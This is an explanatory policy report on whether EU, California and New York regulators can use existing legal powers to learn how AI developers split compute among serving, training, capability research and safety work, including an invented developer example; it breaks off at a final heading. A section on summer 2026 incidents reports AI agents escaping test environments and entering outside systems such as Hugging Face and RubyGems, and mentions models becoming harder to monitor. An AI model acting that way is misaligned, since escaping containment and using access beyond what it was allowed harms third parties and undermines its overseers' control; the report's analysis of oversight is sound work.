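# Can regulators use existing powers to find out how AI developers divide their computing power?

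## What compute records contain and how a regulator can obtain them

Companies that develop large AI models run them on very large numbers of specialised computer chips, which they own or rent. Compute is the processing capacity of these chips. It is commonly measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), operations (the single calculations that the chips perform) or money. Developers use compute to answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference, and to train new models. They also use it to run experiments to find ways to make later models more capable, and for safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour. The compute split is the share of compute that goes to each purpose.

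Developers rarely publish their compute split. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and these laws give regulators some power to obtain information from developers. It is unclear whether that power extends to the compute split. No public source up to early December 2026 shows that any of these regulators has asked for one, so the answer depends mostly on the wording of the laws.

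### Why outsiders want the compute split

One reason to find out how a developer divides its compute is that the split quantifies its priorities. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One percentage point of that is about $100 million. But the share of compute used for safety is a crude measure, because some useful safety work, such as designing a test or reading a model's outputs, needs few chips.

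The split also bears on how fast AI is advancing and why. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for research and development (R&D). His model assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, so doubling R&D compute while labour stays the same raises the rate of progress by about 37%. Once Tadepalli allows for the growth in compute, the share he attributes to AI falls below half, and he concludes that this favours rules that restrict R&D compute. The exponents are assumptions, although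 he argues that his main result does not depend on them. To test the argument, an outsider would need to know how much compute went to R&D in each period.

A third use is to check whether a developer has slowed down. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow. The company expects its figures to shift if developers agree to pace their work.

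### The records and their gaps

Compute records are the internal documents and logs from which someone could work out how a developer divides its computing power. Developers disclose little about how they keep these records, and practices surely differ between companies, but each kind of record has a usual purpose and usual gaps.

| Record | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler logs (a scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips) | Which account ran which job, on how many chips and for how long | The reason for the job, unless somebody entered one |
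| Project or cost-centre tags | The team or budget line behind each job | The purpose of untagged work, and changes of purpose after somebody chose the tag |
| Cloud invoices | How much capacity the company rented, from whom and at what price | What the chips did, and any chips that the company owns |
| Budget papers | How much compute managers planned to give each team | How much each team went on to use |
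| Board presentations | Management's own summary, possibly with a finished split | The method behind the summary, and small categories |

Invoices are the easiest of these records for an outsider to understand, but they are poor evidence of purpose. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a group of data centres in which Anthropic was using one million of Amazon's chips. Most of the chips served customers, but Anthropic switched some to training runs in the evening and paused those runs when customer demand rose during the day. A monthly bill for the chips need not show how they were used. Anthropic's stock market filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". For a developer that works this way, the best evidence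 would be scheduler logs, which show how much compute each job used, joined to project tags that show what the job was for.

Even with complete records, the split depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or money. Anthropic's amended filing states that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year ones, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose that serving customers takes 45% of a company's chip-hours, and that a third of those serving hours cost twice as much as all the company's other hours. Serving then accounts for 52% of the company's compute spending (60 of every 115 units of money).

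Operations differ from money for another reason. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other with this equation:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, so at a fixed price, a dollar can buy more than twice as many operations at 35% as at 15%. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final training runs because chips sit idle between runs and while engineers fix failed jobs. They therefore account for a larger share of spending than of operations. A regulator that asks for "the compute split" without naming a unit lets the company choose which of the two to report.

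### What the public knows about real developers

The best recent estimate is for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware derived it from the registration statement the company filed with the US securities regulator before offering shares to the public. The publication started with $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure across all uses, then subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. That left about $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's internal use of its own models.

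Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total, and training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The second figure depends on the outlet's own estimate for free access. The split reflects scarcity as well as choice, since Anthropic reported that customer demand exceeded its available compute. A year earlier, the same method gave a maximum of 44% for serving, so a split can go out of date within months.

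The accounts do not separate safety work from other research. The only recent figure for safety work is Anthropic's own estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and that R&D driven by AI took about 12% of the same compute. If R&D took about two-thirds of all compute, safety work would be roughly 4% of the total. This calculation is rough because the 6% covers one week while the two-thirds covers half a year, the two figures may use different units, and the 6% depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

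The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so R&D made up roughly 74% of the two combined. The estimate is based on investor documents from September 2024 that journalists had seen, which contained projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $1 billion a year for research compute, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion. Three years would have raised the R&D share to about 77%. For 2025, Epoch AI found a roughly even split between R&D and inference.

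The training runs that produce released models account for a small share of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI and, for two Chinese developers, 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai), all with wide error margins. Under many AI laws, coverage depends on the compute used to train a particular model, so a developer that reports only this figure can leave out most of the compute its researchers use.

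### An invented developer

Real splits are too incomplete to test a legal power on. The following developer is invented, and so are its figures. In one quarter its compute, in chip-hours, divides as follows:

- 45% serves customers
- 20% goes to large training runs
- 27% goes to capability experiments, which look for ways to make models more able
- 3% goes to projects that the company labels as safety
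- 5% goes to work by AI research agents, with no label

AI research agents are AI systems that write code, start experiments and read the results with little human direction. They account for the 5% because a person who starts a project usually has to name a budget line for it, but an agent may launch hundreds of jobs under one general account. Some of those jobs could be safety research and others capability research, and the company's apparent safety share depends on how the jobs are classified and which total is used to calculate it.

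The invented developer's invoices would show none of the five numbers. Its scheduler logs and tags together would give the first four. They would show the fifth only as use by an account, and someone would still have to find out what the account was for. Its budget papers might omit the agents if managers gave them no allocation of their own.

### Filing, demand and inspection

Information can reach a regulator in three ways. The first is filing, where the law requires a company to send certain information at a set time or after a set event, whether or not anyone asks. Filing is predictable and requires little work from the regulator, but the content depends on what the rule lists. Securities law produced the best public figures on Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but its purpose is to inform investors, so Anthropic's accounts divide costs into categories such as cost of revenue and R&D, with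 no line for safety.

The second way is a demand, in which the regulator writes questions that the company must answer. A demand can be much more specific than a filing rule, naming the quarter and the unit of measurement, and it can follow up on an earlier answer. But the regulator has to know what to ask for, and it usually has to state why the law entitles it to an answer. It also matters whether the company must compile new figures or only hand over existing documents, since a developer may never have compiled a breakdown of its compute use.

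The third is inspection, in which the regulator or its experts examine something for themselves. This reduces dependence on the company's account, but only for what the law allows them to examine. An expert with access to a model can test how it behaves, but that access does not by itself extend to the scheduler logs of the cluster that trained it.

Voluntary access falls outside all three. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff for the study that Tadepalli disputes. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence in its conclusions. He also said that Anthropic "redacted a lot", partly because the details were commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. An outside group can learn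 a good deal this way, but the company decides whether to invite it and what it may publish.

### The three legal regimes

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers have extra duties if their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. Their duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the office could only engage with them informally, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.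 The office can now request documentation, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies' revenue. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports from developers, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law.

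New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers' duties under it had not begun as of early December 2026. Amendments in 2026 brought its coverage close to that of California's law, with the same training threshold and the same revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. The amended act gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and, like California's law, leaves lawsuits to the attorney general.

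To obtain compute records under any of these regimes, a regulator must meet two requirements. It needs a legal ground, meaning a duty or a suspected violation that entitles it to this particular information, and its instrument must cover company records, not only the model and the documents that the law names. If the AI Office had good reason to ask about the invented developer's 3% for safety, it would still need an instrument that covers logs and tags. An attorney general whose orders cover almost any company document would still have to connect those logs to a possible breach of the law.

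## Which European duties could make the compute split relevant

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission send a provider a formal information request, but only for documents that the Act already requires and other information that the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. No article of the Act requires a provider to report its compute split, so the Commission would have to base a question about it on some other duty.

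The duties that could make the compute split relevant are in Article 53, which applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55, which applies only to providers whose models pose systemic risk. The voluntary 2025 Code of Practice describes in more detail how providers can show that they meet both.

### Training compute under Article 53

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep technical documentation on each model and to give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the computing resources used to train the model, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

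The AI Office can ask for these figures without arguing that they are relevant, since the Act requires companies to record them. But each figure concerns only one model. The invented developer's documentation would cover only part of the 20% of its compute that went to large training runs, because it would include only the runs behind models placed on the EU market. It would omit abandoned runs, as well as the 27% of compute for capability experiments, the 3% for safety and the 45% for customers. Denain and Wu's estimates show that the gap is large for real companies too.

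Other parts of the Act also treat compute as a property of a model. The presumption of systemic risk in Article 51(2), which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, depends on the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The law uses this number as a rough sign of what a model can do and does not consider the company's priorities. The consultation on the Code's first draft had the same focus. The questionnaire in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) lists "computational resources" as a documentation topic, between training data and energy consumption.

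The other duties in Article 53 are no more helpful. They require providers to give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(3) also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, but only when it uses powers it has under other provisions.

### Risk duties under Article 55

Article 55(1) also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack. None of these four duties mentions compute or any other resource.

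The duty to assess and mitigate risks is the broadest. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, it covers possible systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" extends the duty beyond the finished product, although how far it reaches for unreleased models is a separate question. The word "sources" also helps the Commission, since some sources of risk lie in how the company uses the model.

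These terms are broad, and lawyers will disagree about them. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a legal commentary on these rules, has said that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI can reasonably be read in more than one way. The Code is the most detailed guide to what Article 55(1) requires in practice. Its Safety and Security chapter mainly addresses the four duties, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

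### What the Code requires on resources

Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of that chapter, reproduces the whole Code on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). Several of the Code's provisions deal with the resources that signatory companies give to safety, and the most general is Measure 8.2.

That measure builds on Measure 8.1, under which signatories assign four responsibilities for systemic risk:

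- oversight, typically by a committee of the board
- ownership, by executives who manage the risks and may also run research or product development
- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer
- assurance, for example by internal auditors

Under Measure 8.2, signatories must ensure that "their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources" to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and "computational resources". Signatories can't treat compute as an optional example, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum and applies its definitions to grammatical variations such as "include".

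Measure 8.2 contains no number, ratio or method of calculation. Under Measure 8.1, a company that adopts a model arrangement is presumed to have complied, but Measure 8.2 has no equivalent. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which does not specify an amount.

Appendix 3.4 is narrower and more concrete. Outside evaluators and the teams that carry out the full model evaluations must have "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The appendix does not cover the lighter tests that signatories run at intervals during development.

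The AI Office should receive some of this information without asking. Signatories must send it a Model Report, a document on a model's risks and safeguards, by the time they release the model. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the access and "other resources" that evaluation teams received. A company could meet this requirement with a sentence that contains no figures, but the AI Office could then easily justify asking how many chip-hours the teams received.

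Two other parts of the Model Report relate to compute less directly. Signatories must describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also give a high-level description of the "techniques and assets" they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months. Compute is arguably an asset, but the Code does not define "assets", and a high-level description need not include a percentage.

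Commitment 9 concerns serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach in which a model was involved. Signatories promise to track and report incidents with resources appropriate to the severity of the incident and the model's part in it. The commitment doesn't mention compute, but an investigation may need some, because signatories must analyse the root cause and engineers may have to rerun the model to reproduce what it did. That could justify a question about the compute used in one investigation, but hardly one about a whole quarter's compute.

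Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures. They must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" that form part of their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office that they follow the chapter. They do not have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

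A board's decision on compute for safety under Measure 8.2 looks like one of these key decisions, while a decision to spend 27% of compute on capability experiments does not, at least on its face. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because a board that divides a limited number of chips is likely to decide all the allocations at the same meeting, perhaps in the same table.

### The October 2026 report on Commitment 8

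The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a research report published on 28 October, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 of the Code, which contains Measures 8.1 to 8.3. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and analyses Measure 8.2 "in less depth". It gives implementation priorities for all three measures but a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1.

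According to the abstract, Measure 8.2 "requires appropriate resources to be allocated", including computational resources, with the management bodies overseeing this. On that reading, minutes showing that the board oversaw the allocation would not be enough to comply, and a board that carefully approved too little compute would still be in breach of its commitment.

The report's methods could support a question about compute, but they would also limit it. Alongside the wording, context and purpose of each measure, the report considers two general principles of EU law. Under *effet utile*, a rule should have practical effect, and a commitment to appropriate resources would have little effect if nobody could check the resources. Under proportionality, a public authority should impose no more of a burden than its aim justifies, which favours narrow questions. A research report does not bind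 the courts, so its reading is persuasive at most.

The AI Office also discusses the Code with signatories in a taskforce. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered copyright and the monitoring of released models. The AI Office has not publicly stated an amount or share of compute that would satisfy Measure 8.2.

### The argument from adequacy

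These provisions support the following argument for asking about compute:

1. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks.
2. Doing so takes compute.
3. The Code treats adequate compute as part of compliance.
4. Nobody can judge whether compute is adequate without figures.
5. The figures are therefore relevant to compliance.

Article 55(1) clearly imposes a duty to assess and mitigate, but what counts as fulfilling it is less clear, because a company's "safety" label need not match the legal duty. The invented developer's 3% could include basic research unrelated to the systemic risks of its current models, and omit work that the duty plainly covers. The Code's examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs, which happens while the model is serving customers. If filters took 4% of the compute that serves customers,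 they would use 1.8% of the company's total compute (4% of 45%), and counting them would raise its safety share from 3% to 4.8%. An official who wants to know how much compute goes into mitigating risk may therefore have to look inside the other categories as well.

The amount of compute needed to assess risk varies widely. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval points the model to the relevant code and is cheap to run. BountyBench is more realistic, but its setup and computation cost more. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. The paper suggests that evaluators could start with HonestCyberEval and use the others only if the results are unclear or point to higher risk. A company whose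 model clearly fails that easier test may therefore need little compute for that risk. Some mitigations, such as limiting access to vetted users, need almost none. So a low figure for safety compute doesn't prove a breach, although it may justify further questions.

The plain words of Measure 8.2 and Appendix 3.4 make adequate compute part of compliance for the Code's signatories. One of the chapter's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, adds that risk assessment and mitigation "merit significant investment of time and resources". But the Code is only one way to show compliance with the Act, so a shortfall under Measure 8.2 does not automatically breach Article 55(1). The Commission would still have to explain how the lack of compute left a risk unassessed or unmitigated.

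The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nobody can judge adequacy without compute figures. For model evaluations, the AI Office could look at the tests themselves. If a team repeated its tests, ran them for longer and got the same results, its compute budget was probably adequate, whatever the number. If it cut its tests short, the Model Report might show it. Measure 8.2 is harder to check because it covers risk management as a whole, and no single test shows whether a company has complied. Figures are the most direct evidence there. The law does not require them to be the only possible evidence, though it is an open question how strictly the courts apply Article 91's necessity requirement.

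The AI Office would also need something to compare a company's figures with. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its high-level requirements into working risk management. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that providers partly set for themselves, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She adds that no rule compels companies to disclose these choices as decisions. If she is right, the AI Office would learn little from a figure of 3% alone. It would learn more by comparing that figure with the same company's figure for an earlier quarter, the company's own budget, or figures from other companies that use the same categories.

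### Whether the argument reaches the rest of the split

Even if every step of the argument holds, it may only justify asking about safety compute. Adequacy could depend on the absolute amount. If a company needs three million chip-hours to assess and mitigate its risks, and uses three million, how it uses the rest of its chips would be irrelevant. The AI Office could then ask about the 3% that the hypothetical developer uses for safety, but not about the 27% it uses for capability experiments.

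But the amount of safety compute a company needs depends on how much risky development there is to oversee. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, three million of them for safety. The next quarter, its total doubles, and all of the increase goes to capability experiments and training. Safety still gets three million chip-hours, but there may now be twice as much to test.

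The Code gives this reply some support. Measure 8.2 ties resources to the systemic risks of the company's models and sets no fixed amount. Signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and the Code lists the amount of training compute as one way to define those points. Doubling training compute doubles the number of tests for a company that tests after every fixed amount of it, but not for one that tests monthly. Signatories must also review at least once a year whether their safety measures suit how they develop models now and expect to develop them over the next 12 months.

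But compute is a poor measure of risk. A developer may run thousands of experiments aimed at making a model cheaper to run, none of which adds a dangerous ability, while one training run may produce a model that can plan cyberattacks. The AI Office might learn more from a list of the main research projects than from the 27%. The reply therefore supports asking about the scale and direction of capability research, and a compute figure is only one way to answer.

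A company would weaken its position by pleading a shortage of compute. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity, discuss when it is proportionate for a regulator to require an evaluation. They count compute as part of the burden, which they argue should be weighed against the provider's size and capacity and "the extent to which constraints are self-inflicted". Suppose that the invented developer refuses a demanding test because it cannot spare another million chip-hours. The AI Office could fairly ask what the other 97 million were for. Giving 27 million of them to capability experiments is arguably a self-inflicted constraint, though the paper does not give that example. The whole split would then help to determine whether the demand is proportionate. Anthropic has said that customer demand exceeded its compute, which suggests that a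 company could plausibly plead a shortage.

Measure 8.1 provides a further reason, because it allows the head of research to be responsible for managing the systemic risks that the research creates. If the same executive controls both the capability experiments and some of the safety work, the department's total compute does not show how much went to managing risk. Somebody has to divide the total to find that amount, and doing so would show at least part of the capability share.

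Signatories must also forecast their own progress. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory adopts a Framework, a document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. For risks ranked in tiers, the company must estimate in the Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The Framework must also give the assumptions behind the estimate, and the AI Office receives the document without redactions. R&D compute is an obvious assumption, since in a model like Tadepalli's more of it would bring the date forward. If a company's forecast relies on a figure for R&D compute, the AI Office has a good reason to ask for it. But a company can instead base its estimate on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other providers, and it may then have no compute figure to provide.

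The 5% of compute that AI research agents use is relevant on a separate legal ground, which does not depend on adequacy. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risk. The Code's list of potential sources includes a model's ability to automate AI research, its access to computing power and the level of human oversight. The Code's description of loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess, also mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models. Data on how much compute the agents use, and for what, is therefore information about a possible source of risk. Anthropic's estimate for one week of July 2026 shows that at least one developer can produce such a number.

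The AI Office has the weakest grounds for asking about the 45% of compute that serves customers. The Code lists the number of users among the potential sources of risk, and compute for customers rises with use, but the Office could ask for the number of users directly. It has stronger grounds for asking about compute for filters and other safeguards that run while the model answers requests, because these are safety measures themselves.

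### Signatories and non-signatories

Signing the Code makes these questions easier to ask. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

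Commentators disagree about how much protection this leaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code gives a presumption of conformity, so regulators would have to assume compliance unless someone proved otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that Article 55(2) only lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and that the presumption comes from following harmonised standards, technical standards officially recognised under EU law. The second view fits the Act's text better, so a signatory cannot refuse to answer a question about its safety compute merely because it signed the Code. The AI Office can ask whether the company does what it promised and whether that is enough under Article 55.

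According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. It has therefore made no promise about computational resources under Measure 8.2, compute budgets under Appendix 3.4 or records under Measure 10.1. For Meta, the adequacy argument loses its most explicit support, and the Commission would have to argue directly from the general wording of Article 55(1).

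Article 55 still binds Meta if its models pose systemic risk. Until a provider outside the Code can rely on a harmonised standard, Article 55(2) requires it to show the Commission that it has adequate alternative means of compliance. Meta must therefore explain its own compliance measures, and the Commission can ask what resources they have. The Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories choose, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. If Meta claimed that a small team with few chips could do the same work as the Code's evaluations, compute figures would be an obvious way to test the claim.

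Developers that don't sign the Code of Practice may also face more questions. UGGC Avocats, a French law firm, reports that the Commission has announced stricter controls for non-signatories. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, expect signatories to face potentially fewer audits and easier information requests.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For the adequacy argument this puts it in the same position as a full signatory, because Measure 8.2, Appendix 3.4 and Measure 10.1 are all in that chapter. The difference concerns the documentation that Article 53 requires. xAI did not sign the Transparency chapter, which contains a standard form for it, so it must show by other means that it has recorded its training compute and the other details in Annex XI.

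## Whether the European powers cover compute spent on unreleased models

A question about safety resources helps the AI Office only if the AI Act applies to the work it concerns. Much of a developer's compute goes to models still in training or to experiments that never become a product. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers either.

### Placing a model on the market

Most of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can do this through a download, a cloud service, an application or an API (an interface that other software uses to send requests to the model).

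A model can also count as placed on the market even if the company offers it to no one. Under the FAQ, this applies to models used for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 of the Act excludes models used for purely internal processes that meet neither condition. A model that screens every message sent to a chatbot is plainly essential to the product. A model that writes code for the company's researchers is a harder case, because the company could sell its current products without it. California's law covers internal use through a separate reporting duty.

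### The research exclusion and the model's lifecycle

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. A company can therefore argue that its unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model.

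In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted by PPC Land). Pre-training is the long initial phase in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the lifecycle also covers anything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release. That includes fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. Small trial runs before the large one fall outside the lifecycle.

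The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### The case for each reading

On the lifecycle reading, a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

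The best support for this is that providers must often notify the Commission about a model before releasing it. They must do so within two weeks of learning that the model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training. According to Recital 112, a company can know this in advance because training takes planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources". The notification must give the estimated amount of compute and the method of calculation. Lawmakers evidently expected the Commission to learn about some models, and their compute, during training.

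The risk duties also suggest that the powers cover unreleased models. Article 55(1) covers risks that stem from development, and recitals 114 and 115, which the law firm Freshfields cites in its analysis of the guidelines, refer to the entire lifecycle. In practice, a duty to protect a model that began only at release could come too late, because thieves can copy the model before then.

On the market reading, the duties begin only when the company places the model on the market. Four members of the European Parliament take this view, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", The New Indian Express reports. They made this argument while criticising the EU for shelving a separate law on AI liability, and a gap in the Act helped their case for that law. But the text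 of Article 2(8) supports their reading, and an article of the Act takes precedence over its recitals and the Commission's guidelines.

The market reading can also explain the provisions that seem to contradict it. The notification duty may be a specific exception, which would suggest that lawmakers said so explicitly when they wanted a duty to apply before release. The word "development" in Article 55(1) may mean that a company must look back at how it built a model it now sells.

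The lifecycle reading is also harder to apply to models that never reach the EU market. When a large pre-training run starts, the company may not know whether it will release the model. If it abandons the model or keeps it for its own researchers, it may never become a provider of that model. The Commission would then have to argue that intending to release the model was enough to make the company a provider. The FAQ describes notification as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market", which fits that argument, but a company could still say it never planned to release the model there.

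Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market.

For a model that the company later releases in the EU, the two readings may differ mainly in timing. Under either, the company must have assessed the risks by the release date, and much of that work has to happen during development. For a model that stays inside the company, the text better supports the market reading, unless the internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market.

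### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. These incidents all happened during testing, so they are real cases to which the research exclusion might apply.

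The Commission's position on these incidents is narrower than its lifecycle reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, an unnamed official told the outlet "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

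The comparison makes sense as policy, but the Act's text gives it less support. The definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market but does not establish when a company's duties begin. The exception for real-world testing does not fit easily either, since Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Nobody at OpenAI planned to test an agent on Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

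The exclusion for a model ends once a company has placed that model on the market. If a model involved in an incident was already on sale in the EU, the company could not rely on the exclusion for it, even though the incident happened in a test.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, the AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient and sent information requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that day that requests had gone out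 but did not name the recipients.

In November, Virkkunen gave Portuguese journalists a different sequence, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said that the August 2026 requests were general and went to all the main AI companies, and that specific questions about the incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The public accounts do not explain the difference. Euronews may have linked the general requests to the incidents, or the AI Office may have sent an earlier set of questions that Virkkunen did not mention.

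The November questions cover how many incidents occurred, what happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wants information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the reported questions is about compute. The closest request Uuk describes is in an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about their compute use.

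The Commission has also treated at least one other testing incident as reportable. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. This is evidence of how the Commission reads the law, but no court has confirmed that reading. The companies' answers do not settle the point either, because both signed the Code of Practice and so have reasons to cooperate that do not depend on how Article 2(8) applies to testing.

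Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first and that formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). No public source up to early December 2026 reports a formal finding, a fine or a court case under the AI Act over the incidents. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny, but it sued under California's computer crime law rather than the AI Act.

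### The invented developer under each reading

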